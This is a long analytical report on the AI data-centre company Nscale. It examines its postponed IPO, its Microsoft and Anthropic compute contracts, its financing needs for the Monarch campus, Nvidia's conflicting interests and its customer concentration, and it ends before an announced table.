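Nvidia's interests in Nscale conflict. As a supplier, it gains from high chip prices, which reduce Nscale's margins and the value of Nvidia's shares in it. As a customer, it wants cheap capacity, and as a guarantor, it wants Nscale to keep enough cash to pay its rent. Nvidia's chip business is so much larger than its stake in Nscale that it would probably put chip sales first. Other shareholders therefore cannot assume that Nvidia will give Nscale a discount, and they have reason to examine the prices Nscale pays.

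Nvidia also supports companies that compete with Nscale for chips, sites and customers. It backs CoreWeave, and in October it was discussing investing several hundred million dollars in Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had just withdrawn its own IPO, according to 龙. An Nvidia team also helps neoclouds look for scarce sites with available power. Nvidia benefits from having several healthy neoclouds because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are developing their own chips and may come to need fewer of Nvidia's. But it does not need Nscale to be one of those neoclouds, and without a duty to give Nscale priority, it could send scarce chips to a rival.

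Anthropic gives Nvidia a more specific reason to help. Anthropic uses chips from several makers, so a building full of Vera Rubin systems would give Nvidia a larger share of its spending. One investor told The Information that this probably explained Nvidia's interest in the Monarch guarantee. However, Nvidia's interest is in the project rather than in Nscale, and under the proposed terms it could take over the building and look for another owner if Nscale failed.

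Nscale also depends on Nvidia's willingness to keep investing. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia's push into such deals, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amendment. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reported that pending deals with both neoclouds relied on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, which made it less likely to cut back suddenly but did not oblige it to sign the Monarch guarantee.

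## Microsoft's contracts, site by site

When Nscale filed in September 2026, Microsoft had agreed to pay it up to $43.8 billion through December 2033. This sum comes from statements of work that the companies signed between September 2025 and April 2026, according to the filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). A statement of work is an order under a broader agreement, and it usually names the site, the equipment, the price and the delivery schedule. The $43.8 billion excludes optional extensions, and Microsoft owes the money only if Nscale delivers the capacity and keeps it available.

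Microsoft appears to be a customer of Nscale but not a shareholder. One press report also called it an investor, but neither The Energy Mag nor the research firm Sacra names it among the backers in Nscale's funding rounds. The confusion may come from an $812 million "AI investment partnership" with Microsoft that Sacra lists. That figure is almost certainly the €695 million Nscale itself plans to spend in Portugal, converted into dollars.

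### From $14 billion to $43.8 billion

In September 2025, Microsoft and Nscale announced plans for a site at Loughton, Essex, around the time of a separate agreement for Narvik in northern Norway. On 15 October, Nscale (2025) added Texas and Portugal and presented the four sites as one programme of about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Nscale would do the work with Dell and through a joint venture with Aker in Norway.

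The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025) valued the programme at up to $14 billion, while Techzine's *Nscale signs mega contract with Microsoft for AI data centers* put it at up to $24 billion, citing CNBC and the Financial Times. The lower figure probably covers only part of the programme. European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* ties the $14 billion to Texas and Portugal and reports a separate $6.2 billion contract for Narvik. Both contracts work out at about $120,000 per GPU, as does $24 billion divided among 200,000 GPUs. By the time of the filing, Microsoft's commitment had less than doubled if measured from $24 billion, but appears to have tripled if measured from $14 billion.

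Most of the increase seems to have come from newer chips. In April 2026, Nscale announced it would supply Microsoft with more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs, the chips in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, at Narvik in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). It also agreed to install more than 66,000 at Sines in Portugal, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. If these two orders accounted for the whole increase of nearly $20 billion, Microsoft would be paying about $206,000 per Rubin GPU over the life of the contracts. That price is plausible for a newer generation and close to the $231,000 average for all the GPUs Nscale had not yet switched on.

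The Texas order has probably changed too, because it was for 104,000 GB300s, and Nscale's total by August could have included at most 95,000. A switch to Rubin GPUs there would account for some of the increase, but the 234 megawatts that Nscale leases in Texas would support only about 75,000 of them. That assumes about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, as in Nscale's plans for Monarch.

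### Texas, Portugal and Norway

| Site | Chips for Microsoft | Power | Planned start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barstow, Texas | about 104,000 GB300s, as first announced | about 240 MW | third quarter of 2026 | few, if any, running at the end of August |
| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 GB300s | about 20 MW | first quarter of 2026 | Portuguese capacity started in the first half of 2026 |
| Sines expansion | more than 66,000 Rubins | second building of 200 MW | not reported | agreed |
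| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 GB300s | 230 MW for the whole campus | not reported | not reported |
| Narvik expansion | more than 30,000 Rubins | part of the same 230 MW | 2027 | agreed |
| Loughton, England | about 23,000 GB300s | 50 MW, with room for 90 MW | first quarter of 2027 | Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 |
| Monarch, West Virginia | about 430,000 Rubins | up to 1,350 MW | late 2027 | letter of intent only, dropped in summer 2026 |

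Texas is the largest site under contract, and its timetable is unclear. In October 2025, Nscale promised service in phases from the third quarter of 2026, and The Energy Mag reported that Nscale would install all the chips within 12 to 18 months, or by about April 2027. Computer Weekly gives the third quarter of 2027 as the start, which may be a misprint or a sign of delay. In either case, Nscale could have had little of the site in service by the end of August 2026, because it had only about 25,000 GPUs running across all its sites. If those included the 12,600 at Sines, at most about 12,400 were running everywhere else, including Norway.

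Nscale has also leased the Texas site for longer than Microsoft has agreed to use it. The ten-year lease cannot end before October 2035, even if it began when the companies announced it, while Microsoft's existing commitments end by December 2033. Nscale would owe nearly two more years of rent, or more than $350 million at the average rate, unless Microsoft extended its contract or another customer took over the site, where the chips would by then be several generations old.

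In the original wording of its October announcement, Nscale (2025) said Microsoft had an option on a second phase of 700 megawatts in Texas from late 2027. In November 2026 the Financial Times and then Reuters reported that Microsoft had declined the expansion months before the IPO filing. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Reuters report, the Financial Times estimated that the option might have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale.

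On 5 November Nscale corrected the year-old announcement, saying the sentence about Microsoft's option had been wrong. In the corrected text, Nscale says only that the campus could grow to 700 megawatts. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Reuters' unnamed source, who said Microsoft turned down an option. The companies may still have been negotiating the option when Nscale made the announcement. The refusal did not reduce the $43.8 billion, which excludes optional extensions, and Microsoft's existing Texas agreement continues. The same source said Nscale was discussing the unused capacity with several other large customers. Figure's order for GPUs at Barstow may take some of it.

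In Portugal and Norway, Microsoft's orders would use almost all the power planned for them. At the Monarch ratio, 66,000 Rubin GPUs need a little over 200 megawatts, about the capacity of the second building at Sines. At Narvik, the 52,000 GB300s would need about 120 megawatts at the ratio Nscale planned for Texas, and the Rubin GPUs would need about 94 more. That leaves little of the campus's 230 megawatts for other customers, so Nscale could not easily cover its costs there with income from them if Microsoft's capacity came late.

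### What Microsoft can do if a site is late

Contracts for computing capacity usually protect the customer against delay in several ways, but press accounts of the filing give few details of Microsoft's protections.

| Contract term | Usual effect of a delay | What accounts of the filing report |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery deadline | Nscale breaches the contract if it misses the date | Contracts contain milestones; no dates for Microsoft's sites |
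| Acceptance test | Microsoft doesn't pay until the equipment works as agreed | Payment depends on delivery; no details of a test |
| Credits | Nscale reduces later bills to compensate for the delay | Contracts contain penalties; no amounts |
| Termination right | Microsoft can cancel the late capacity | No terms for Microsoft |
| Prepayment | Nscale may have to return money it has already received | No amount or refund terms for Microsoft |

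SEC rules let companies redact terms from the contracts they file if those terms are not material to investors and the company normally treats them as confidential. Companies often redact prices and service standards. If Microsoft could cancel a large part of the $43.8 billion because of a delay, that right would be much harder to treat as immaterial, so investors could reasonably expect the prospectus to describe it.

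Microsoft negotiated strong terms in a similar deal with IREN, an Australian data-centre company. In November 2025 IREN announced a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with GB300s, also in Texas. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% and could terminate if IREN missed its delivery dates. Nscale may have accepted similar terms, since it had a shorter record than IREN and was selling the same chips. A prepayment would also help explain how Nscale could equip the Texas site with a loan that seems too small. If Microsoft did prepay, it would have had more reason to insist on a right to cancel and get its money back.

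Suppose Microsoft agrees to pay $10 million a month for five years, with a credit of 10% of the monthly fee for each month of delay and a right to cancel after six months of delay. If Nscale is three months late, it receives $30 million of revenue later than planned and owes $3 million in credits. After six months, Microsoft can cancel, and Nscale would then lose the whole $600 million. The take-or-pay clause does not help Nscale during the delay because it applies only once the capacity is available.

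A right to cancel would be worth most to Microsoft if rental prices had fallen since it signed, because it could rent elsewhere for less or use the threat of leaving to get a lower price from Nscale. If prices had risen, it would probably keep its cheap contract and wait. Late delivery can therefore bring back the price risk that Nscale's long contracts are supposed to remove, mostly to Microsoft's benefit.

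### The letter of intent for Monarch

On 17 March 2026, Nscale announced a letter of intent to provide Microsoft with up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity at Monarch (Nscale, 2026). The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) put this at around 430,000 GPUs, more than twice the size of the October 2025 programme. Caterpillar was to supply equipment to generate power on site from natural gas, so the campus would not depend on the public grid. Microsoft's capacity would start to arrive in late 2027, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

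Before Microsoft withdrew, measuredai pointed out in *Microsoft's Monarch Option* that the letter was non-binding. A contract creates duties that a court will enforce, usually by making the party that breaks it pay for the other's loss. A letter of intent normally records what two companies expect to agree while leaving both free to withdraw. They may still have to settle the price, design or delivery dates, or get board approval. Some clauses can still be binding, such as a promise to keep the talks confidential or not to negotiate with anyone else for a time.

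Courts look at what the parties wrote and did as well as at the document's title. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered Texaco to pay more than $10 billion for interfering with Pennzoil's deal to buy part of Getty Oil, even though Pennzoil and Getty had not signed a final contract. Since then, companies have had good reason to state that a preliminary document does not bind them. Some American courts will enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, but such a promise does not oblige the parties to reach a deal.

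Nscale had agreed to buy the owner of the undeveloped site and planned more than $20 billion of investment in the campus and its power plant. Measuredai estimated that the servers would cost about another $50 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft's letter could help Nscale attract suppliers and investors, but it did not oblige Microsoft to pay for any of this, so lenders could not count on the rent until Microsoft signed a contract.

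Microsoft had signed only a letter of intent for Monarch, so its withdrawal did not reduce Nscale's contract value. It withdrew in the summer while reviewing its data centres and how much it relied on power generated on site, according to Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*. The question of on-site power applied directly to Monarch, which was to run on its own gas-fired power. Microsoft's withdrawal does not suggest that AI companies in general had lost interest in the site, because Google also held talks with Nscale about the campus and Anthropic eventually took the first building.

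### The exit from Loughton

Loughton was much smaller than Monarch but more prominent politically. Nscale and Microsoft announced it during President Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called it the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre, meaning one that would keep computing capacity within Britain. The £2 billion site was to supply Azure with about 23,000 GB300s from early 2027.

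Nscale could not get electricity to the site in time. The 90-megawatt grid connection was already late before Microsoft left, and Data Centre Review reported that Nscale was looking for other power sources to keep the project on course for 2027. British media later reported that grid officials had told Nscale to expect no power until the 2030s. That would delay the project by at least three years, long enough for the planned GB300s to become badly outdated. Nscale could not fix the problem quickly with money alone, because a connection to a crowded grid can depend on new lines and substations that the developer doesn't control.

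The Telegraph reported Microsoft's withdrawal on 18 October 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day. *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried by BNN Bloomberg, gives both companies' accounts. Microsoft said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. It gave no reason in the remarks AFP quoted. Nscale blamed the electricity supply, saying "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts". It said it would stay with the Loughton project and was exploring other power sources there and other places to expand in Britain.

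These accounts are compatible, and the grid delay would be reason enough for Microsoft to leave. But Microsoft also chose to take less from Nscale than planned at other sites. The latest statement of work behind the $43.8 billion dates from April 2026. After that, Microsoft dropped Monarch and left Loughton, and it turned down the Texas expansion at some point before the filing. It may have avoided two sites with power arrangements it disliked, or it may have been limiting how much it rents from Nscale. The public evidence doesn't show which, because nobody has reported why Microsoft turned down the Texas expansion.

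It is also unclear how Microsoft could leave Loughton. If it had signed a binding order, it may have used a right to cancel because of the expected delay, or Nscale may have agreed to release it. If the companies had only a preliminary agreement, Microsoft would not have needed a right to cancel or Nscale's consent. AFP described the arrangement as an agreement to lease capacity, which suggests a contract but doesn't prove that the companies signed a statement of work.

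It is also unclear whether the $43.8 billion included Loughton. The dates allow it, because the statements of work go back to September 2025 and Microsoft's exit became public a month after the filing. A person familiar with the matter told AFP that Loughton made up only a small part of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, which suggests that it was included. But Nscale knew about the grid problem and could have left the site out. Accounts of the filing do not break down Microsoft's total by site.

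If Loughton was included, it was probably worth between $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion. The lower figure applies the price of about $120,000 per GPU to the 23,000 planned there. The higher figure is the $24 billion estimate minus the reported values for Texas, Portugal and Norway. Losing that amount would cut Microsoft's commitment by 6% to 9% and Nscale's total contract value by less than 4%. In early November the chief executive of Aker called the lost Microsoft business a "minor contract", according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). Aker had an interest in reassuring investors, but if the remark was about Loughton, these estimates support it.

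## Anthropic's contract and the money needed to fulfil it

On 25 August 2026, Anthropic signed agreements to rent about 460 megawatts of computing capacity at Monarch for six years. It may pay up to $44.6 billion, slightly more than Microsoft's maximum across all its sites. When Nscale filed its prospectus three and a half weeks later, it had not built the data centre and had no binding commitments for the money to build it.

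The deal became public through Aker, which describes Nscale as its second-largest holding. According to Data Centre Review, Aker disclosed a contract of about $45 billion in a regulatory announcement, and Reuters named Anthropic as the customer, citing an unnamed source. Anthropic has since filed for its own IPO, and its prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, October 2026).

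### The price of the capacity

Spread evenly over six years, the contract would bring in about $7.4 billion, or $16 million per megawatt, each year. The industry often measures such deals in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Bloomberg compared Anthropic's 460 megawatts to the electricity that about 345,000 American homes use at any one time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

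At the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU planned for Monarch, Anthropic would get nearly 150,000 GPUs and pay about $300,000 for each over the six years, or $5.70 an hour. Nscale's total of running and contracted GPUs rose by about 172,000 during August, which is consistent with this estimate of the number of GPUs.

Anthropic's price per GPU appears to be almost 50% higher than the roughly $206,000 that Microsoft may be paying for the same generation. A longer contract or the cost of generating power on site could account for much of the difference. Nscale may also have charged more because Anthropic is a less established customer than Microsoft. Both prices are rough estimates, and the $44.6 billion figure is a maximum.

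Anthropic needs more capacity soon. It has acknowledged that demand for Claude put "inevitable strain" on its network and made the service less reliable at busy times, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. But it has other suppliers, and The Next Web lists a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack, another data-centre company, and a $45 billion deal with SpaceX.

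### A campus with its own power plant

Monarch covers up to 2,250 acres. In March 2026, Nscale agreed to buy the site's owner, American Intelligence & Power Corporation, in a deal that also gave it the power project (Nscale, 2026). 8090 Industries, one of that company's two sponsors, co-led Nscale's Series C the same month, so it had an interest on both sides of the purchase.

The on-site gas plant will feed a microgrid, a local power network that can run without the public grid. Nscale calls it the first state-certified AI microgrid in the United States and says it could eventually supply more than 8 gigawatts. The plant lets Nscale avoid the kind of wait for a grid connection that delayed Loughton, but Nscale must do work a utility would normally do, including installing generators, securing a gas supply and keeping spare units in case some fail. If the plant is late, the chips will sit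 idle even if the building is ready.

Anthropic is due to occupy the first of three planned buildings, in place of Microsoft. The Vera Rubin chips should start coming online in late 2027, 14 to 16 months after Anthropic signed. A conventional site usually takes 24 to 36 months. Nscale controlled the site before Anthropic signed, and prefabricated modules can save time, but the schedule leaves little room for a delay like the six months Nscale had lost at Glomfjord by October.

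Nscale has also said it could deliver up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports from 3 December. That is more than four times what Anthropic has rented and about 50% more than the 1.35 gigawatts planned for the three buildings. Nscale may have enlarged the campus, or the 2 gigawatts may be generating capacity, which has to exceed what the computers use. Anthropic is the only customer publicly known to have signed for any of Monarch's capacity.

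### How the financing condition works

Anthropic can terminate if Nscale fails to secure the money for the project or fails to bring it into service on time, 东方财富网 reports from the filing. The contract therefore has to pass several stages before it produces rent:

1. Anthropic signs, and Nscale adds up to $44.6 billion to its contract value.
2. Nscale has to secure the construction money by a deadline.
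3. If Nscale misses the deadline, Anthropic may terminate. It could also choose to wait, or ask for a lower price in return for more time.
4. If Nscale raises the money, it still has to deliver on schedule, because Anthropic can also terminate over a late project.
5. Nscale can charge for each block of capacity once Anthropic accepts it.

Press accounts of the filing do not give the funding deadline or mention a cure period, which is extra time to fix a breach before the other side can act on it. These details matter now that Nscale has postponed its listing. If the deadline were in January 2027 with no cure period, money from a share sale in March would come too late unless Anthropic agreed to wait. If the deadline were in June, Nscale would have about three months after the sale to arrange the loans. No termination by Anthropic had been reported by early December, so either the deadline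 was still ahead or Anthropic had decided not to use its right to terminate.

The accounts do not report a deposit from Anthropic either, though customers sometimes pay one. *What the Price Believes*, an analysis of the S-1 by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), refers to "$19.2bn of customer cash to come". If this means prepayments from all customers, they would equal nearly a fifth of Nscale's contract value, about the proportion that Microsoft agreed to prepay IREN. A 20% prepayment from Anthropic would be about $8.9 billion and would make the financing much easier. But the phrase could also refer to ordinary rent, so it is weak evidence of such a deposit.

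### Why the loan and the contract need each other

Lenders normally provide most of the money for an AI data centre. They rely on the customer's rent for repayment and take the chips as security in case the rent stops. The owner pays for the rest with equity, which is shareholders' money and is lost first if the project fails.

Nscale's $1.4 billion GPU-backed loan of February 2026 followed this pattern. It pays for chips to serve contracts in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised Nscale. City AM reports that the customers had already signed the contracts and that the lead lenders were the investment firms Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx.

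On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced two American loans, worth about $3 billion, that had received investment-grade ratings. Such a rating means an agency considers default unlikely, which usually lowers the interest rate and lets cautious institutions lend. Given Nscale's losses, the ratings probably depend more on its customers' promises to pay than on its own finances. Microsoft is the main customer at the Texas site. Anthropic has a much shorter financial record, so lenders may want more protection before they rely on its rent.

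Suppose Anthropic's building costs $30 billion and lenders provide 80% of it. Nscale would borrow $24 billion and raise $6 billion in equity. At 8% interest, repaying the loan in equal yearly instalments over six years would cost about $5.2 billion a year. Anthropic's rent of $7.4 billion would leave $2.2 billion for fuel, staff, repairs, taxes and a return to the owners. If the building opened a year late, Nscale would owe about $1.9 billion in interest with no rent to pay it from. Nscale could reduce the yearly payments by borrowing over a longer period against the building and power plant, which should outlast the first chips.

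The financing condition makes this kind of borrowing circular. A lender wants a firm contract before it commits, but Anthropic's contract is not firm until the lenders commit. Lending first is also risky. If a bank advanced $5 billion and the other $25 billion never came, the tenant could leave and the bank could be left with a claim on a half-finished building.

Developers usually get round this by having the lenders, the owner and the customer negotiate separate agreements that all take effect on the same day, once every condition in them has been met. A financing condition protects Anthropic from being tied for years to a building that nobody has paid for, so it is no sign that Anthropic doubts the project. But a single closing is harder to arrange for a $30 billion project than for Nscale's loans so far, the largest of which was $1.85 billion.

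A guarantee from a stronger company could also make lenders less dependent on Anthropic staying as a customer. Nvidia was discussing one in October, but it would cover only the debt for the building, perhaps $5.5 billion, and the chips cost far more.

### What the $30 billion covers

Reports of Monarch's cost range from $5.5 billion to about $71 billion because they count different things.

| Cost | What it covers | Cost per gigawatt |
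|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion | Anthropic's building without computing equipment | $12 billion |
| More than $20 billion | The 1.35-gigawatt campus and its power plant, without servers | at least $15 billion |
| At least $30 billion | Anthropic's building, almost certainly with its chips | $65 billion |
| $71 billion | The whole campus and its power plant, with $47 billion of chips | $53 billion |

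The $71 billion figure comes from planning documents cited by The Next Web, and some reports round it to $70 billion. Nscale would need the full amount only if it found customers for the other two buildings. The $47 billion for chips is about $109,000 per GPU, which suggests the sum includes complete servers and networking.

Nscale has to raise $30 billion in debt and equity to complete one data centre for Anthropic, according to 东方财富网. Dina says Nscale still needs this money for the "Anthropic campus". The building alone would cost only about a fifth as much, so the $30 billion must cover more than the building.

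The $30 billion is high compared with the planning documents. Anthropic's building accounts for about a third of the campus's capacity, and a third of the campus's planned $71 billion cost is $24 billion. Servers may have become more expensive since Nscale or its predecessor drew up the plans. At measuredai's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's servers would cost $23 billion, and a third of the campus's other costs would add about $8 billion. The $31 billion total is close to both the $30 billion minimum and the $32 billion that other reports give, so both figures probably refer to the same building. Nscale may also have to pay upfront for roads, gas pipes and generators that later buildings will share.

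When it filed, Nscale hoped to raise $3 billion from the share sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026). The $3.1 billion of convertible notes would bring the total to $6.1 billion, about a fifth of $30 billion.

The two sums come to about a fifth of the project's cost, which is what the owner would have to contribute if lenders provided 80%. They could therefore have supported the whole project, but only if Nscale spent all of the money on Monarch. It also has to pay for equipment at other sites and cover its operating losses, which were about $345 million a quarter. Without the share sale, the project would lose $3 billion of equity and could lose access to another $12 billion of debt, because at 80% borrowing each dollar of equity supports four dollars of loans.

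Even with the $6.1 billion and a $5.5 billion loan for the building, Nscale would still need more than $18 billion, mainly for chips. That is about four times the total of the $1.4 billion and $3 billion loans it arranged in 2026.

### The fall in the expected valuation

In September, reports put Nscale's likely valuation at $35 billion, more than double that of its March funding round. The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026) called the company's potential "untested". Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton in October raised further doubts, and *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) linked it directly to the listing. By late October, Payne's target was $30 billion.

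东方财富网 reports that investors suggested a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion, 37% to 47% below that target. Investors tend to value a new company against similar ones that already trade, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in November. Nscale has far less capacity in service than those companies, so it will find it hard to justify a high valuation while their shares are falling.

At a lower valuation, Nscale has to give up more of itself to raise the same amount.

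| Valuation after the sale | Share of Nscale sold to raise $3 billion | Share sold to raise $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 10% | 20% |
| $19 billion | 16% | 32% |
| $16 billion | 19% | 38% |

Cape Fear Advisors estimated in October that Nscale was worth $16 billion if it delivered its existing contracts. Any higher price, in its view, assumed that Monarch would fill up and that the financing would follow. The bottom of the investors' range is also $16 billion. This may be a coincidence, but investors could reasonably give little credit for a campus that has no financing. If that is what they are doing, Nscale faces a second circular problem, because funding Monarch would raise its share price, and a higher share price would make Monarch easier to fund.

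The suggested range is still 10% to 30% above the March valuation. Investors in that round would not necessarily lose money on a listing at $16 billion, though Nscale had announced more than $45 billion of new contracts since they bought their shares.

### The move to 2027

The first reports of a delay came in the second week of November. Dobler's *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026) cited a Telegraph report on 10 November that Nscale might postpone the listing to 2027. A day later, 界面's *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026) reported that executives were considering whether to pause preparations. Nscale still filed its amended prospectus on 12 November, which kept the listing possible whenever conditions improved.

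By early December, press reports treated the delay as settled. Nscale was considering an IPO in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though unnamed sources said the date could still change and might move forward. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to weaker confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain, Norway and elsewhere.

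A March 2027 listing would give investors more information. From mid-February, SEC rules would generally require Nscale to include audited accounts for all of 2026, which would show the cost of the debt it took on after June. Investors might also know by then whether Nvidia had signed the Monarch guarantee, but they would still have to buy before Monarch was running. Rijo reports that directors, executives and nearly all existing holders are expected to agree not to sell for 180 days after the listing. Those holders could therefore start selling in September 2027, before Anthropic's first chips are due.

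### Cash for 2027

In the November amendment, Nscale also said it would need additional financing in 2027, having previously stated that its existing cash resources would last at least 12 months. Dobler (2026) reported this need too, in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*.

SEC rules require a company to discuss whether it can meet its cash needs over the next 12 months, so management has to examine the question before answering it. The new statement replaced a more reassuring one within about two months, which makes it much stronger evidence of a shortage than the general warning that Nscale "will require additional capital".

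The change could simply reflect how much Nscale plans to build in 2027, and does not mean that the company was about to run out of money. Monarch's first chips are due towards the end of that year, so moving the 12-month period forward from September to November would include more of that spending. Higher costs or delayed customer payments could also explain the change. The press accounts do not separate the financing Nscale needs for Monarch from what it needs for its existing business. The split matters because Nscale could postpone Monarch more easily than its interest payments.

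Nscale has also slowed its hiring. Justin Osofsky, the chief operating officer, introduced the slowdown, which is due to last until the IPO is complete, according to unnamed sources cited by 东方财富网. The savings will be tiny next to Monarch's $30 billion cost. Nscale spent $51.3 million on product and technology in the first half of 2026, less than 0.2% of that amount. But the savings could help it go longer between fundraisings.

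### The case for private funding

Nscale's best argument that it can manage without a listing for now is its record of raising money privately. Between February and September 2026 it arranged about $9 billion in loans, new shares and convertible notes. Milbank says lenders offered more than Nscale asked for in the February loan. When Nscale announced the loan, Payne said the company was "seeing massive demand for AI infrastructure" and called borrowing against GPUs a key step in meeting it.

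Nscale can also show lenders more capacity in service. Dina reports that Nscale's active contracts were worth about $6.4 billion at the November filing, up from $2.6 billion at the end of August. Each site that opens brings in rent and makes the next delivery date more believable. Nscale could raise the money for Monarch in parts, with a guaranteed loan for the building, loans against the chips as they arrive, and equity from a partner that wanted a stake only in the campus.

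But the $9 billion is less than a third of what Anthropic's building needs, and Nscale has committed much of it elsewhere. It borrowed the $3 billion for Texas and North Carolina and most of the $1.4 billion for Europe, so it cannot simply move that money to West Virginia. Private investors are also likely to ask for better terms when the share prices of CoreWeave and Nebius fall.

A listing would help Nscale borrow as well as sell shares. Unnamed sources told reporters that it would give the company access to more types of debt, and lenders generally find it easier to assess a company that publishes regular accounts and can sell more shares if it runs short of cash. Private money could fund Nscale until March and perhaps pay for the first work at Monarch, but raising the full $30 billion privately would be much harder without Nvidia's guarantee or a large prepayment from Anthropic.

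## How much depends on two customers, and the risks the filing names

Anthropic and Microsoft account for about 85% of what Nscale's customers could pay under signed contracts. But Anthropic pays no rent yet, so the customer concentration in Nscale's current revenue is quite different.

### Shares of contracts and of revenue

| Customer | Maximum value at 31 August 2026 | Share of contract value |
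|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others | $15.0 billion | 15% |

By the November amendment, the total had grown to $105.8 billion, according to Dina. If neither maximum had changed, the two companies' combined share had fallen to about 84%.

Microsoft supplied about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the filing. That was about $24 million. In the first half of 2026, a customer that Nscale does not name supplied 52%, or about $73 million. Press accounts do not reproduce the filing's full list of customers above 10% of revenue, so it is unclear who came second.

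The unnamed customer is probably Microsoft. Nscale's Portuguese capacity started during the half-year, and Microsoft's 12,600 GPUs at Sines would be about half of all the GPUs Nscale had running. At $120,000 per GPU over an assumed five years, they would bring in about $25 million a month, so three months of full service would produce roughly the reported sum. But Nscale named Microsoft for 2025, and it is unclear why it would withhold the name in 2026. The customer could also be Nvidia. If its $1.2 billion rental had begun by the end of August, it would make up nearly half of the contracts in service at that date.

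Nscale's revenue became less concentrated, with customers other than the largest paying about $9 million in 2025 and $67 million in the first half of 2026. This may not last, because Anthropic will pay no rent before late 2027, and Microsoft holds about 74% of the remaining contract value. If Nscale opens its other sites roughly in proportion to their value, Microsoft's share of revenue will return to about its 2025 level. Anthropic's payments would then reduce that share as Monarch filled up. With every contract running, Anthropic would pay $7.4 billion a year, about 41% of the $18.1 billion total.

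### The remaining $15 billion

Nvidia accounts for $1.2 billion of Nscale's contract value, and other customers account for $13.8 billion. That $13.8 billion is a small part of the total but nearly 100 times Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026, so these customers could matter a great deal over the next two years. Some are AI developers, and they may include ByteDance, for which Nscale is developing Glomfjord. However, 金融界 reports that the September filing does not mention ByteDance. The total may include ByteDance's contract without naming the company, or the two companies may not have signed a binding contract by then.

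The August total probably doesn't include Figure, the humanoid robot maker. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) reported that Nscale and Figure signed their deal on 3 September, three days after the cut-off. Nscale could have counted the deal only if Figure had made a binding commitment earlier.

It is also unclear whether Nscale has since added the Figure deal to its total contract value. That total rose by $2.4 billion between the end of August and the November filing, less than the deal's $3.5 billion. If Nscale did add the whole amount, its other contracts must have shrunk by at least $1.1 billion, which Microsoft's exit from Loughton could explain.

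Figure may rent up to 100,000 GPUs. At the average of $231,000 for each GPU that Nscale has yet to switch on, $3.5 billion would pay for about 15,000. Most of the 100,000 therefore appear to be GPUs that Figure hopes to rent but hasn't ordered.

Figure may also struggle to pay. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, it had raised only $1.9 billion from investors. To cover the rent, it will have to raise much more money or sell a lot of robots. The announcements also leave some doubt about how firmly Figure has promised to pay. Nscale (2026) called the deal a "multi-year strategic partnership", and Reuters described the $3.5 billion as computing resources that Nscale would commit to Figure. A commitment by Figure to pay for capacity would be worth more to Nscale's lenders than Nscale's own commitment to supply it.

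According to *Nscale Figure deal* (Dina, 2026), the deal also gives Nscale a stake in Figure, and Nvidia has invested in both companies. If Nscale pays cash for its shares, Figure could use the money to pay rent, which Nscale would record as revenue. The stake could be profitable if Figure succeeds, but if Figure fails, Nscale would lose both a customer and its investment.

### What losing Anthropic would cost

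Without Anthropic, Nscale's contract value at the end of August would fall from $103.4 billion to $58.8 billion, and Microsoft's share would rise from 42% to about 74%. Nscale's revenue would not change at first, but the company would lose the rent it expected from late 2027 and its only known customer at Monarch.

The damage would depend heavily on how much Nscale had already built. The table uses the earlier assumptions that Anthropic's building costs $30 billion and that 80% of this is borrowed at 8% and repaid in equal instalments over six years. It also assumes that Nscale spends $1 billion of its own money before construction.

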